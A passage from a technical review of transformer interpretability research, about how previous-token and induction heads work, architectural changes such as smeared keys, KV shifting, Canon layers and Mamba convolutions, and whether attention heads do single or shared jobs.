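It is unclear how head 5.1 in GPT-2 small gets its longer match. The model could use separate offsets, a relay of previous-token heads or a weighted blend. It could also use detokenization, in which early layers join tokens such as "Libert" and "arian" into one vector, so a head that matches that vector has in effect matched two tokens. Experiments on the synthetic models can't test this possibility because their symbols don't combine into words.

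The usual tests for induction heads also can't identify n-gram heads. When a block of random tokens is repeated in full, a one-token match and a ten-token match point to the same position, so both kinds of head score well. Xu's test repeats only a single token, so a head that needs two matching tokens would score poorly. A test based on the cat example would distinguish the two kinds by placing the same token after two different predecessors, following each copy with a different token, and then repeating the token after one of those predecessors. Running this test on every head in several large models would show how common n-gram heads are, and removing the early heads one at a time would show which offsets they depend on.

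## Architectures that supply the previous token directly

The n-gram heads that Akyürek and colleagues added by hand carry out a complete matching operation. Other researchers make a smaller change, giving the network the previous token directly and letting it learn the matching during training. If previous-token heads exist mainly to supply that token, a network with this change should learn induction sooner, or with fewer layers, and should need the heads less.

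### Why one attention layer is not enough

In "my cat saw her cat", a previous-token head tags "saw" with the word before it, "cat". Without that tag, a head at the second "cat" can find only the first "cat". That position can't hold the answer, "saw", because the causal mask stops it from attending to later words.

Position information doesn't solve the problem. Consider four texts that all end in "cat", with the word that induction should predict:

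| Text | Next word |
|---|---|
| cat saw dog ate cat | saw |
| cat ate dog saw cat | ate |
| dog saw cat ate cat | ate |
| dog ate cat saw cat | saw |

Take a single head with no feed-forward layer after it. Let $F$ be the logit of "saw" minus the logit of "ate", multiplied by the softmax denominator. The denominator is always positive, so $F$ has the same sign as the logit difference. Multiplying by it also turns the head's weighted average into a plain sum, in which each token adds an amount that depends only on its identity and position (the current token is "cat" every time). The first and last texts together have the same words in the same positions as the middle two, so

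$$F_1 + F_4 = F_2 + F_3$$

But correct predictions need $F_1$ and $F_4$ to be positive and $F_2$ and $F_3$ to be negative. No choice of weights can do this.

This argument doesn't apply to a layer with several heads or a feed-forward part, which can combine information from different tokens, but such a layer has to be much larger. *Phase Space Attention* (Maitra, Sood and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that one attention layer can't solve induction unless the number of bits available to each head grows in proportion to the context length. In an experiment in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a one-layer transformer needed vectors of 128 numbers to recall tokens from sequences of length 500, while 16 were enough for a two-layer one. The one-layer model presumably gathers most of the context at one position, and the feed-forward layer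 then extracts the token to recall.

### Smeared keys

The second layer is necessary only because an induction head's keys have to depend on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the keys. In their "smeared key" models, each head has one extra trainable number $\alpha$, and its key at position $j$ becomes

$$\hat k_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda)\, k_{j-1}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma(\alpha)$$

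where $\sigma$ keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

Changing $\lambda$ can switch a head from one pattern to another. Suppose the query at the final "cat" scores 10 against a pure "cat" key and 0 against any other. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the key at "saw" is mostly the key of the preceding "cat", so "saw" scores 8 and the two copies of "cat" score 2 each. The head attends to "saw" and copies it, which is induction in a single layer. With $\lambda = 0.8$, "saw" scores 2 and each "cat" scores 8, so the head attends to copies of the current token.

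Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, the difference jumps from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models never show this jump. With smeared keys, one-layer models gained in-context learning, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual.

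Part of the normal delay therefore seems to come from learning the previous-token step. Singh and colleagues' clamping runs also suggest this, since supplying the copied token shortened the plateau but didn't remove it. Olsson and colleagues regard their architecture test as weaker evidence for large models, where the change made less difference and other mechanisms could also contribute to in-context learning.

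### Shifting keys and values

RWKV, a recurrent language model from 2023, uses a related method called token shift. It mixes neighbouring tokens before computing keys and values, with a separate trainable proportion for each coordinate:

$$k_t = W_K\big(\mu \odot x_t + (1-\mu) \odot x_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. RWKV differs from a transformer in many other ways, so its overall performance is weak evidence about the effect of the shift.

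Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, made the change in ordinary transformers, with four trainable numbers for each key–value pair:

$$\hat k_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat v_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that a single head can exactly match an idealised induction head by taking its key from the previous token and its value from the current one ($\alpha_1 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$). The two-layer construction they compare it with uses vectors twice as wide, because the previous token needs its own space in the residual stream. The comparison doesn't prove that every two-layer model needs the extra width.

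In the toy experiments, a one-layer model with the shift learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary four-layer model was no faster than the two-layer one. The shift made no difference when the task was to memorise about 200 fixed three-token phrases, so it seems to help with matching in the context rather than with storing common phrases in the weights.

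The average over eight benchmarks also rose in the larger models, from 36.5 to 38.6 with 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and from 38.1 to 38.8 with 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. These are single runs on private data, but the training loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was lower with the shift for all five random seeds. Extending the shift to tokens two or three back brought no further improvement, which is consistent with the rarity of offset-two heads in ordinary models.

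Maitra and colleagues tested whether queries or keys need information about the previous token. Their method takes a query or key vector and adds $\gamma$ times its change since the previous token. In small one-layer models, induction accuracy was 95% when they changed only the keys and 81% when they changed both. Changing only the queries left accuracy below chance. As with the four texts above, the head can't find "saw" unless the key there reflects the word before it, no matter how much information the query carries about the current position.

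The other results are mixed. In a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters, induction formed in all three runs with $\gamma = 0.8$, after 717 steps on average. Without the change, it formed in two of three runs, after 2,700 steps. But on another small induction task, $\gamma = 0$ was the best setting at every depth tested, and the unmodified model reached 99% within 500 steps, which left little room for improvement.

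### Canon layers

Smeared keys change only one part of an attention head. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers can mix neighbouring tokens anywhere in the network. At position $t$, a Canon layer computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r}$$

A Canon layer is a short convolution over four tokens, with separate weights for each coordinate. The full version has Canon layers in four places in every block: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward layer; and inside the feed-forward layer.

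Allen-Zhu found that even fixed random weights, rather than learned ones, improve performance notably. But adding the same proportion of a neighbour in every coordinate, such as 40% of the previous token's vector and 20% of the one before, can make a model worse. Random weights effectively give each distance its own direction, so later layers can separate the contributions of tokens at different distances. A previous-token head's OV circuit does something similar when it writes its tag in separate directions. If a random transformation works, the exact form of the tag matters less than whether later layers can distinguish it from the current token.

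Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers by training small transformers on artificial tasks. In one task, Depo, the model is given links between items in scrambled order and must name the item $k$ links after a given one, without writing out intermediate steps. When trained on questions of up to eight links, an ordinary RoPE model scored close to zero even at four links, while the same model with Canon layers exceeded 50% at eight. Overall, Allen-Zhu estimates that the layers increase reasoning depth two to four times.

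Saving one previous-token head can't explain a gain of this size, since that saves at most one attention layer. Three other results also count against such a simple explanation:

- In a harder version of the task, each link takes up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than a Canon layer can cover. The ordinary model failed completely, and the Canon model reached high accuracy at 16 links.
- Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of the gain.
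- In some runs, the learning curves for one-link questions were nearly identical with and without Canon layers. The difference appeared only for longer chains.

Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers mainly speed up learning. To answer a three-link question, a model may have to store details at earlier tokens that two-link questions never required. The training signal from the three-link question must reach those tokens to correct what they store. In an ordinary transformer, the signal can reach them only through attention, which must first learn which tokens to attend to. A Canon layer provides a short, direct route at every depth. Allen-Zhu expects the ordinary model to catch up with unlimited training. The three results above are stronger evidence against the one-saved-layer explanation than for Allen-Zhu's, which would need a direct measurement of the training signal at earlier tokens.

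The effect is most striking in transformers with no position encoding, which scored almost zero on the artificial tasks without Canon layers. Adding the layers brought them roughly level with RoPE models, and slightly ahead on Depo, though they remained weaker on a nested-grammar task that depends on longer distances. These results fit Barbero and colleagues' proof that a first-layer head without position encoding can't pick out the previous token. The convolution supplies information about the order of nearby tokens, which the attention scores lack.

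Adding a Canon layer only to the first block recovered even less of the gain in these models than in RoPE models, so these models benefit from receiving information about neighbouring tokens again at many depths. A similar benefit could explain why some ordinary models have strong previous-token heads in later layers, such as layer 11 of OLMo 1B, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### What held at larger scale

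At a typical academic scale of 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of web text, the benefit of Canon layers for ordinary RoPE models was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeats the comparison with at least ten times as much text. Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers, half of them with Canon layers, at two learning rates per setting. The table gives the better result for models trained on a trillion tokens. The last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

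| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

In every setting, the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run on the 13-benchmark average. The text savings are less exact because MMLU scores fluctuate by two or three points between checkpoints.

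Unlike the other models, the Canon models also applied RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, since Canon layers do some of its work with nearby tokens. The results therefore measure the combined effect of both changes. This matters most for long inputs, where using less RoPE may help by itself. When asked to recall a birth year stated among 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, slightly beyond the training length, ordinary models scored at most 2.6% and Canon models scored 27–70%. Part of that gap may come from using less RoPE rather than from the convolution.

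The gain in reasoning depth mostly didn't carry over to models trained on web text. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of those other people was born. Guessing is right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and Canon layers didn't make any model reliable. Allen-Zhu suggests that web text contains too few examples of this kind of reasoning, while the artificial tasks train it directly.

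All four layers together add 0.07–0.15% to the parameters of these transformers. The first implementation slowed the forward pass by 12.4% and the backward pass by 14.1%, but merging the convolutions with neighbouring operations reduced the added time to 2.1–3.3% of each training step. Two much larger open models now also use short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys. Both models also apply them to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers.

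Allen-Zhu also added Canon layers to three architectures that replace attention with a fixed-size running summary and already had one short convolution per layer. The simplest, gated linear attention, gained up to 2.8 points on the 13-benchmark average. Gated DeltaNet, which corrects its summary at each token, gained about half as much, and Mamba2 clearly improved at only one of three sizes. Allen-Zhu infers that the more elaborate update rules already supplied some information about neighbouring tokens.

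### Short convolutions in Mamba

Mamba2's predecessor, Mamba, also keeps a running summary. Each layer first passes its input through a short convolution, normally four tokens wide, and then updates the summary. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested narrower convolutions. Their task, associative recall, lists pairs and then repeats the first item of one pair, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3.

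Two-layer Mamba models learned the task with a convolution two tokens wide. Their accuracy was close to zero with a width of one, which does not mix neighbouring tokens, or with no convolution. Based, an architecture that alternates short convolutions with a more efficient form of attention, also failed when Arora and colleagues replaced its short convolution with a long one.

To find where each model stores the link between "C" and "3", they replaced the first "C" with another letter, then restored the original vector at one position just before the second layer. The figures are the average probabilities of the right answer in the largest models.

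| Architecture | Unaltered | First "C" replaced | Restored at "3" | Restored at final "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

In the transformer and Based, the first layer attaches "C" to "3", as in ordinary induction, and the second layer uses that link. Mamba's first layer already moves the answer to the final "C".

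Arora and colleagues then looked inside that layer and found that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that worked to any extent, the convolution carried the first letter to the *next* letter, so "F" received both "C" and "3". The rest of the layer then retrieved the answer from there. This is still two-step induction, but both steps happen in one layer, and the link forms one token later than in a transformer. A two-token convolution can't reach from "C" to "F", so models with that width presumably form the link at "3".

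Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, work out the two-token case in a simplified one-layer model. The convolution makes two copies of the input and shifts one of them forward, so that each position holds its own token $x_t$ and the previous token $x_{t-1}$. The running summary stores every such pair, and a query retrieves

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, \langle x_{\tau-1},\, x_t \rangle$$

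which adds up the tokens whose predecessors match the current one. An induction head computes nearly the same thing but uses a softmax to sharpen the match. The weights of a trained linear model had almost exactly the predicted block structure. Recall was nearly perfect with a two-token convolution and failed completely without one.

Even so, Mamba doesn't always need the convolution. Arora and colleagues also used a task in which a randomly generated grammar determines how the two related items are linked, so they can be several tokens apart. Without convolutions, the largest Mamba model still gave the right answer a probability of 93%, compared with 92% for Based. On this task, Mamba stored the link at the answer and retrieved it in the second layer, as a transformer would. The recurrent part of Mamba can therefore do the linking itself, although it didn't learn to when the items were always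 adjacent.

In a Mamba model trained on ordinary text, a convolution also moves information about names forward. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 370-million-parameter model on a three-name version of the name-identification task. Layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck, and each name affected that layer's recurrent state one token after the name appeared.

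To check whether an earlier layer had shifted the names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the inputs to the convolution's four weights one at a time. At the token after a name, replacing the input to the weight that reads one token back had the large effect, which indicates that the shift happens in layer 39. They don't know why the layer shifts the names. One possibility, based on Koren and colleagues' circuit, is that it stores each name together with the token after it, but the name task doesn't obviously require this pairing.

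### Fixed heads in translation models

Earlier work on translation fixed where most heads attend instead of adding a supply of nearby tokens. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, replaced all but one head in each encoder layer with fixed patterns based only on position. Translation quality stayed about the same, and with little training data it improved by up to 3 BLEU points.

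*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) went further and fixed every self-attention head in the encoder and decoder to look at nearby words. Translation scores fell only slightly in four language pairs. Also fixing the heads that connect the translation to the source sentence, which have to find the right word wherever it is, lowered scores much more.

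These experiments support Voita and colleagues' finding that positional heads are important in translation encoders. They don't show that one head per offset is enough, because the models still had many heads attending to nearby words. The result also might not hold for a language model. A head with a fixed pattern can supply the previous token, but it can't search the text for a matching one, so a model with only such heads would have no induction heads.

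### What happens to the previous-token heads

The gains in these experiments show that the content of nearby tokens is useful and that ordinary attention learns to supply it slowly. They don't show that an ordinary transformer has one dedicated head for the job. A smeared key could replace either a single dedicated head or the combined output of several partial ones, and in-context learning would appear earlier in both cases. Canon layers are even harder to compare to a single previous-token head, since they act on three earlier tokens at four places in every block.

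The studies mostly compare loss, accuracy and learning speed, although counting the previous-token heads in models with and without these layers would be more informative. Xu and colleagues came closest to such a count. They checked whether each of the 128 key–value pairs in their trained 2.9-billion-parameter model gave more weight to its own token or to the previous one.

| | Value mainly from own token | Value mainly from previous token |
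|---|---|---|
| **Key mainly from own token** | 50 | 9 |
| **Key mainly from previous token** | 17 | 52 |

The starting values were random, so each cell would have held about 32 pairs before training. The lower-left cell, whose arrangement allows induction in one layer, held 17 pairs after training, roughly half its starting number. Training moved most pairs to one of the two arrangements in which key and value come from the same token. Those two cells already held 90 pairs after 20 billion of the 500 billion training tokens. Much of the benefit could therefore come from a minority of heads, although Xu and colleagues didn't remove any heads to check.

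The usual attention scores would also be misleading for the 52 pairs in the lower right. Because both key and value are shifted, a head that attends to its own position reads mostly from the previous token. It would look like a current-token head on an attention map but copy what a previous-token head would copy. Similarly, a head in this group that appears to attend one token back mostly copies the token two back. Any count of previous-token heads in such a model would have to combine the attention weights with the shifts. Comparing attention maps alone could suggest that the heads had disappeared when the model had only moved the offset into its keys and values.

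## Decomposing the heads: single units or shared work

The surveys and interventions described so far mostly count or remove whole heads. But an attention layer stores the query weights of all its heads side by side in one matrix, and does the same for keys and values. Training could put several jobs into one head or spread one job over several. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by splitting a small language model's weights into parts that can span several heads.

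### Splitting weights instead of heads

The model has 67 million parameters, four layers of six heads each, and RoPE. The method finds the parts and tests them at the same time:

1. It writes each of the 24 weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers as a sum of simple parts. Each part detects one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output.
2. A second network estimates, for every token, how much the model needs each part.
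3. The method removes the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage. It then adjusts the parts and the estimates so that the model's output changes as little as possible.
4. It also penalises every part that counts as needed, which keeps their number low.

Without the third step, the method could learn a separate part for each text that just reproduced the model's output there. Such parts would interfere with one another when several were active on the same text. After training, about 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

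The parts also split up the attention scores. Let $\alpha_c(i)$ be the strength with which query part $c$ responds at position $i$, and $\beta_d(j)$ the strength with which key part $d$ responds at position $j$. The score in head $h$, before scaling, is

$$s^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_{c,d} \alpha_c(i)\,\beta_d(j)\,\big\langle u_c^{(h)},\, R_{j-i}\, w_d^{(h)} \big\rangle$$

where $u_c^{(h)}$ and $w_d^{(h)}$ are the slices of the two parts that belong to that head, and $R$ is the RoPE rotation. The responses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every head in the layer, and only the slices differ. Layer 1, the second layer, has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, so each of its scores is a sum of 720 terms.

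### One pair of parts, several heads

Head 1 of layer 1 (L1H1) is the model's strongest previous-token head, but it puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads, including some in the same layer, also give that token substantial attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to one query part and one key part. The model needs the query part on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. In most of the layer's heads, this pair raises the scores of nearby tokens and has a weak or negative effect on distant ones. If both parts also respond with fairly steady strength, the pair's effect depends on distance alone. The pair would then resemble the hand-built RoPE heads of Chen and colleagues, which read a coordinate that is the same for every token. The pair favours recent tokens in general, and the previous token most.

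Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part made no visible difference to average attention. The query part also combines with other key parts, so removing it doesn't isolate the pair's effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores on example texts, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared.

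A head in this model can copy at most 128 dimensions of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so no single head can pass on everything about the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared five of the layer's heads, leaving out L1H4, which shows little previous-token behaviour. The directions these heads read from overlapped about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less, and the directions they write to overlapped slightly more than random matrices would.

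The heads therefore seem to copy mostly different information, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this lets the layer copy more information than a single head could. They call the evidence weak. Heads that had not learned to divide the work would also overlap little, since two random 128-dimensional subspaces of this stream share only about a sixth of their dimensions on average.

Attention to the previous token can copy a property of that word without induction. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. In the last layer, query and key parts that are active on almost every token direct attention from "lost" to "princess", and a value part copies information associated with women. Removing the part that writes this information into the residual stream changes the top prediction to "his". Elhage and colleagues had already seen some heads copy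 gender and number in this way.

### Could the method have created the sharing?

The penalty in step 4 favours parts that span several heads. Suppose each of the six heads in a layer had its own previous-token mechanism, and all six read the same constant direction in the residual stream. Because they share that direction, a single part can hold all six mechanisms, which would then count as one needed part on nearly every token instead of six. Removing that part would disable all six at once, even if none depended on the others.

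The ablation therefore shows that the heads share an input, but not that they work together. Removing only L1H1's slice of the query part, and in a separate run only the other heads' slices, would show how much later layers depend on L1H1 and how much on the other heads.

The spread across heads is still informative, because the method can also assign a function to one or two heads when the weights are concentrated there. For example, another query part in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the model depends on it mainly when "it" or "there" comes before the verb. Its weights are largest in L1H3, smaller in L1H5, and negligible in the other heads.

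It also assumes that a good explanation uses few parts, each as simple as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a stand-in for what they really want, a short description of the whole computation, and they don't claim it is the best choice. Three of their own checks show how far the result is from a complete account:

- **Accuracy:** With only the needed parts switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.
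- **Robustness:** Supposedly unneeded parts can still matter. The divergence from the model's normal output is 0.83 when a search for harmful combinations runs for 20 steps, but 40 when it runs for 320.
- **Repeatability:** When the team ran the method twice, the parts from one run had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28 with their closest matches from the other, compared with 0.01 before training.

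The low repeatability is the most relevant to previous-token heads because a second run might divide the same attention differently. The pair described above has the largest weights in the layer and is almost always active, so it may be more stable than most parts. However, an average over all parts can't confirm this.

### Several jobs in one head

L1H1 gives the remaining 40% or so of its attention to other tokens, including syntax boundaries such as punctuation, brackets and newlines. For these boundaries, the same query part combines with a second key part, which is necessary on only 16% of tokens. This key part also responds to some common words, such as "the" and "and".

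The second pair affects attention most at longer distances and contributes in most of the layer's heads, though over different ranges. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while L1H1 seems mainly to increase boundary tokens' attention to themselves. Attention to recent tokens and attention to boundaries therefore share a query part and compete within the same softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that boundary information could help the model close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation.

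A head in a much larger model combines jobs that have even less in common. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for examining what a head does across many kinds of text. They applied it to an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, that was already known for measuring the width of a line. They found three behaviours:

- **Newlines:** The head attends from one newline to the previous one. Heads in the layer before it count characters, and together they give the line's width.
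- **Years:** The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words:** The head attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The last two behaviours would raise the head's previous-token score on ordinary text, since the earlier piece is usually one token back. They could be the same function, joining pieces of a split item, as Ferrando and Voita's subword-joining heads do. Linking newlines doesn't join pieces of a split item, and it has no fixed offset.

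Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto their main directions of variation, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. This is suggestive, but numbers and word pieces already have different vectors, so they could form separate clusters even if the head treated them alike. They use these projections only to generate hypotheses.

They also examined which residual stream features become similar after passing through the head's weights. For a feature that represents years, the closest matches all related to years, so the head doesn't seem to treat years as one case of a broader category.

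The same analysis gave the opposite result for a middle-layer head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. Its key weights bring the feature for "correct answer" close to other features that mark relevant content, although these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head follows one broad rule of finding the content the model is about to repeat.

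The line-width head is better described as doing several jobs, at least for years and newlines. The case for separating years from long words is weaker because the comparison of features covers only years. The description "joins split years" is also not quite accurate, since the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test, which would replace the head with three new ones that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce its output.

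A head that does several jobs can still produce unambiguous output, because it writes in many directions and can use different ones for different jobs. For example, a later induction head could read a clean previous-token tag from a head that also handles newlines. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart.

Most heads may have several tasks. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that only around 10% of GPT-2 small's heads have a single task. The paper breaks the attention outputs into many simpler features and examines the ten most closely tied to each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. The researchers judged relatedness by eye and acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads. The count is also based on what heads write, and a head that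 always copied the previous token could write many unrelated features while following a single attention rule.

### The case for clean heads

Many models contain a head that fits the simple label almost perfectly. GPT-2 small's head 4.11 gives the previous token 99% of its attention, and Xu found at least one very selective head in each of six models. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) reports similar heads in translation models whose attention weights can be exactly zero. In its most flexible model, four heads attend to the previous word with a median average weight of 95.9%.

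One such head can also be enough, as Singh and colleagues showed with an image task. The label makes correct predictions too. The previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues found through an English task also ranked highest on random tokens, and the label accounted for most of what induction keys do in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests. These results would be surprising if the label were only a loose description of shared work.

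A broader test of simple labels comes from Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had language models write short Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone, then chose the best program in the whole collection for each head. To score a program, they divided the overlap between predicted and actual attention by the total area the two cover. If a program misplaces a share $m$ of the attention, its score is

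$$\frac{1-m}{1+m}$$

A program that always picks the previous token would score 98% on a head that gives that token 99% of its attention, but only 43% on one like L1H1. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with three billion parameters. An appendix, however, gives averages of 61% and 67% for the first two. A score of 69% means a program misplaces about 18% of the attention.

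Hayes and colleagues also replaced the best-fitting quarter of the heads with their programs, which raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Simple rules therefore seem to describe many heads fairly well. But many of the easiest heads to describe attend mainly to the first token, and in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. In GPT-2 small, the early layers were generally harder to fit than the later ones. These results provide little evidence about previous-token heads in particular.

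Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, test whether heads can attend by position alone. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model, they froze the attention patterns of a quarter of its heads. Each frozen pattern depended only on the earlier token's position and its distance from the current token. The final perplexity was only 0.77% higher than an ordinary model's. When they froze the heads after training, perplexity rose by about 8%, so the rest of the network normally has to adapt to the frozen patterns.

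The frozen heads were mostly in early layers, but few can have been sharp previous-token heads. On average, they gave only 19% of their attention to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads in the same layers.

This doesn't show that sharp heads depend more on content, because Li and colleagues chose the heads whose attention weights varied least, a measure that favours diffuse heads. If a sharp head moves 10% of its attention from one token to another, the squared changes in its weights add up to 0.02. A diffuse head with 1% on each of 100 tokens could move 25% of its attention, by raising half of those weights by 0.5 percentage points and lowering the rest by the same amount, and its squared changes would add up to only 0.0025.

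### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

The most direct disagreement is between L1H1's 60% and the near-perfect figures from other models. These come from different models and different kinds of text:

| Model | Head | Text | Attention to the previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model (Bushnaq and colleagues) | L1H1 | Random tokens and ordinary text | About 60% |
| GPT-2 small (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | 4.11 | Repeated random tokens | 99% |
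| Pythia 1B (Xu) | 3.5 | Random tokens, last position only | Over 99.9%, converted from a ratio |
| 24-layer model with latent attention (S and colleagues) | 3.3 | Children's stories | 97% |

Random text can make a head look purer than it is. Such text contains few syntax boundaries and almost no properly split words or years, so a head like the one in Claude Haiku 3.5 would rarely do anything else on it. But the choice of text can't explain the whole difference, since the head with 97% was tested on stories.

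Model size may matter more. The four-layer model has 24 heads, while the other three have between 128 and 192. With fewer heads, each may have to do more jobs, while a larger model may be able to use one head almost entirely for attending to the previous token. Hayes and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why simple programs fit larger models better. Nobody seems to have tested this by training otherwise identical models with different numbers of heads.

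An average of 60% attention to the previous token is also ambiguous. The head could give that token 60% every time, or nearly everything at some positions and very little at others. In the first case, the head writes a blended tag at every position, which a later induction head can still use. In the second, the tag is clean at some positions and missing at others, so induction would fail at particular tokens. The distribution of the head's previous-token attention across positions would distinguish these cases.

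The two sides also use "shared" and "single" differently. Luger and colleagues, who published about a month after Bushnaq and colleagues, wrote that they knew of no confirmed example, in a real language model, of a behaviour spread across several heads. They were looking for behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token attention in the four-layer model doesn't meet that standard, because each head visibly attends to recent tokens. Under Bushnaq and colleagues' looser standard, several heads share a behaviour if the same parts of the weights produce it in all of them.

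A near-perfect head and a shared mechanism can therefore exist in the same layer. If every head received the same preference for recent tokens, one head could amplify it enough to attend almost only to the previous token, while the others combined it with different preferences. An attention survey would find one clean head and several partial ones, much as Xu did in OLMo 1B, while a decomposition of the weights might find a single pair of parts, and both descriptions would be correct.

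Showing that one head is enough for a task also doesn't establish that the model relies on that head alone. In the princess example, six parts alone raise the probability of "her" from 59% to 90%. But when Bushnaq and colleagues partly restored the other parts in the most harmful combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.05%. A version that held up much better under the same test needed 150 parts. The six parts can produce the answer, but the model also uses others to suppress competing predictions. Likewise, a single previous-token head can be enough for induction in an experiment, even if the intact model relies on several.
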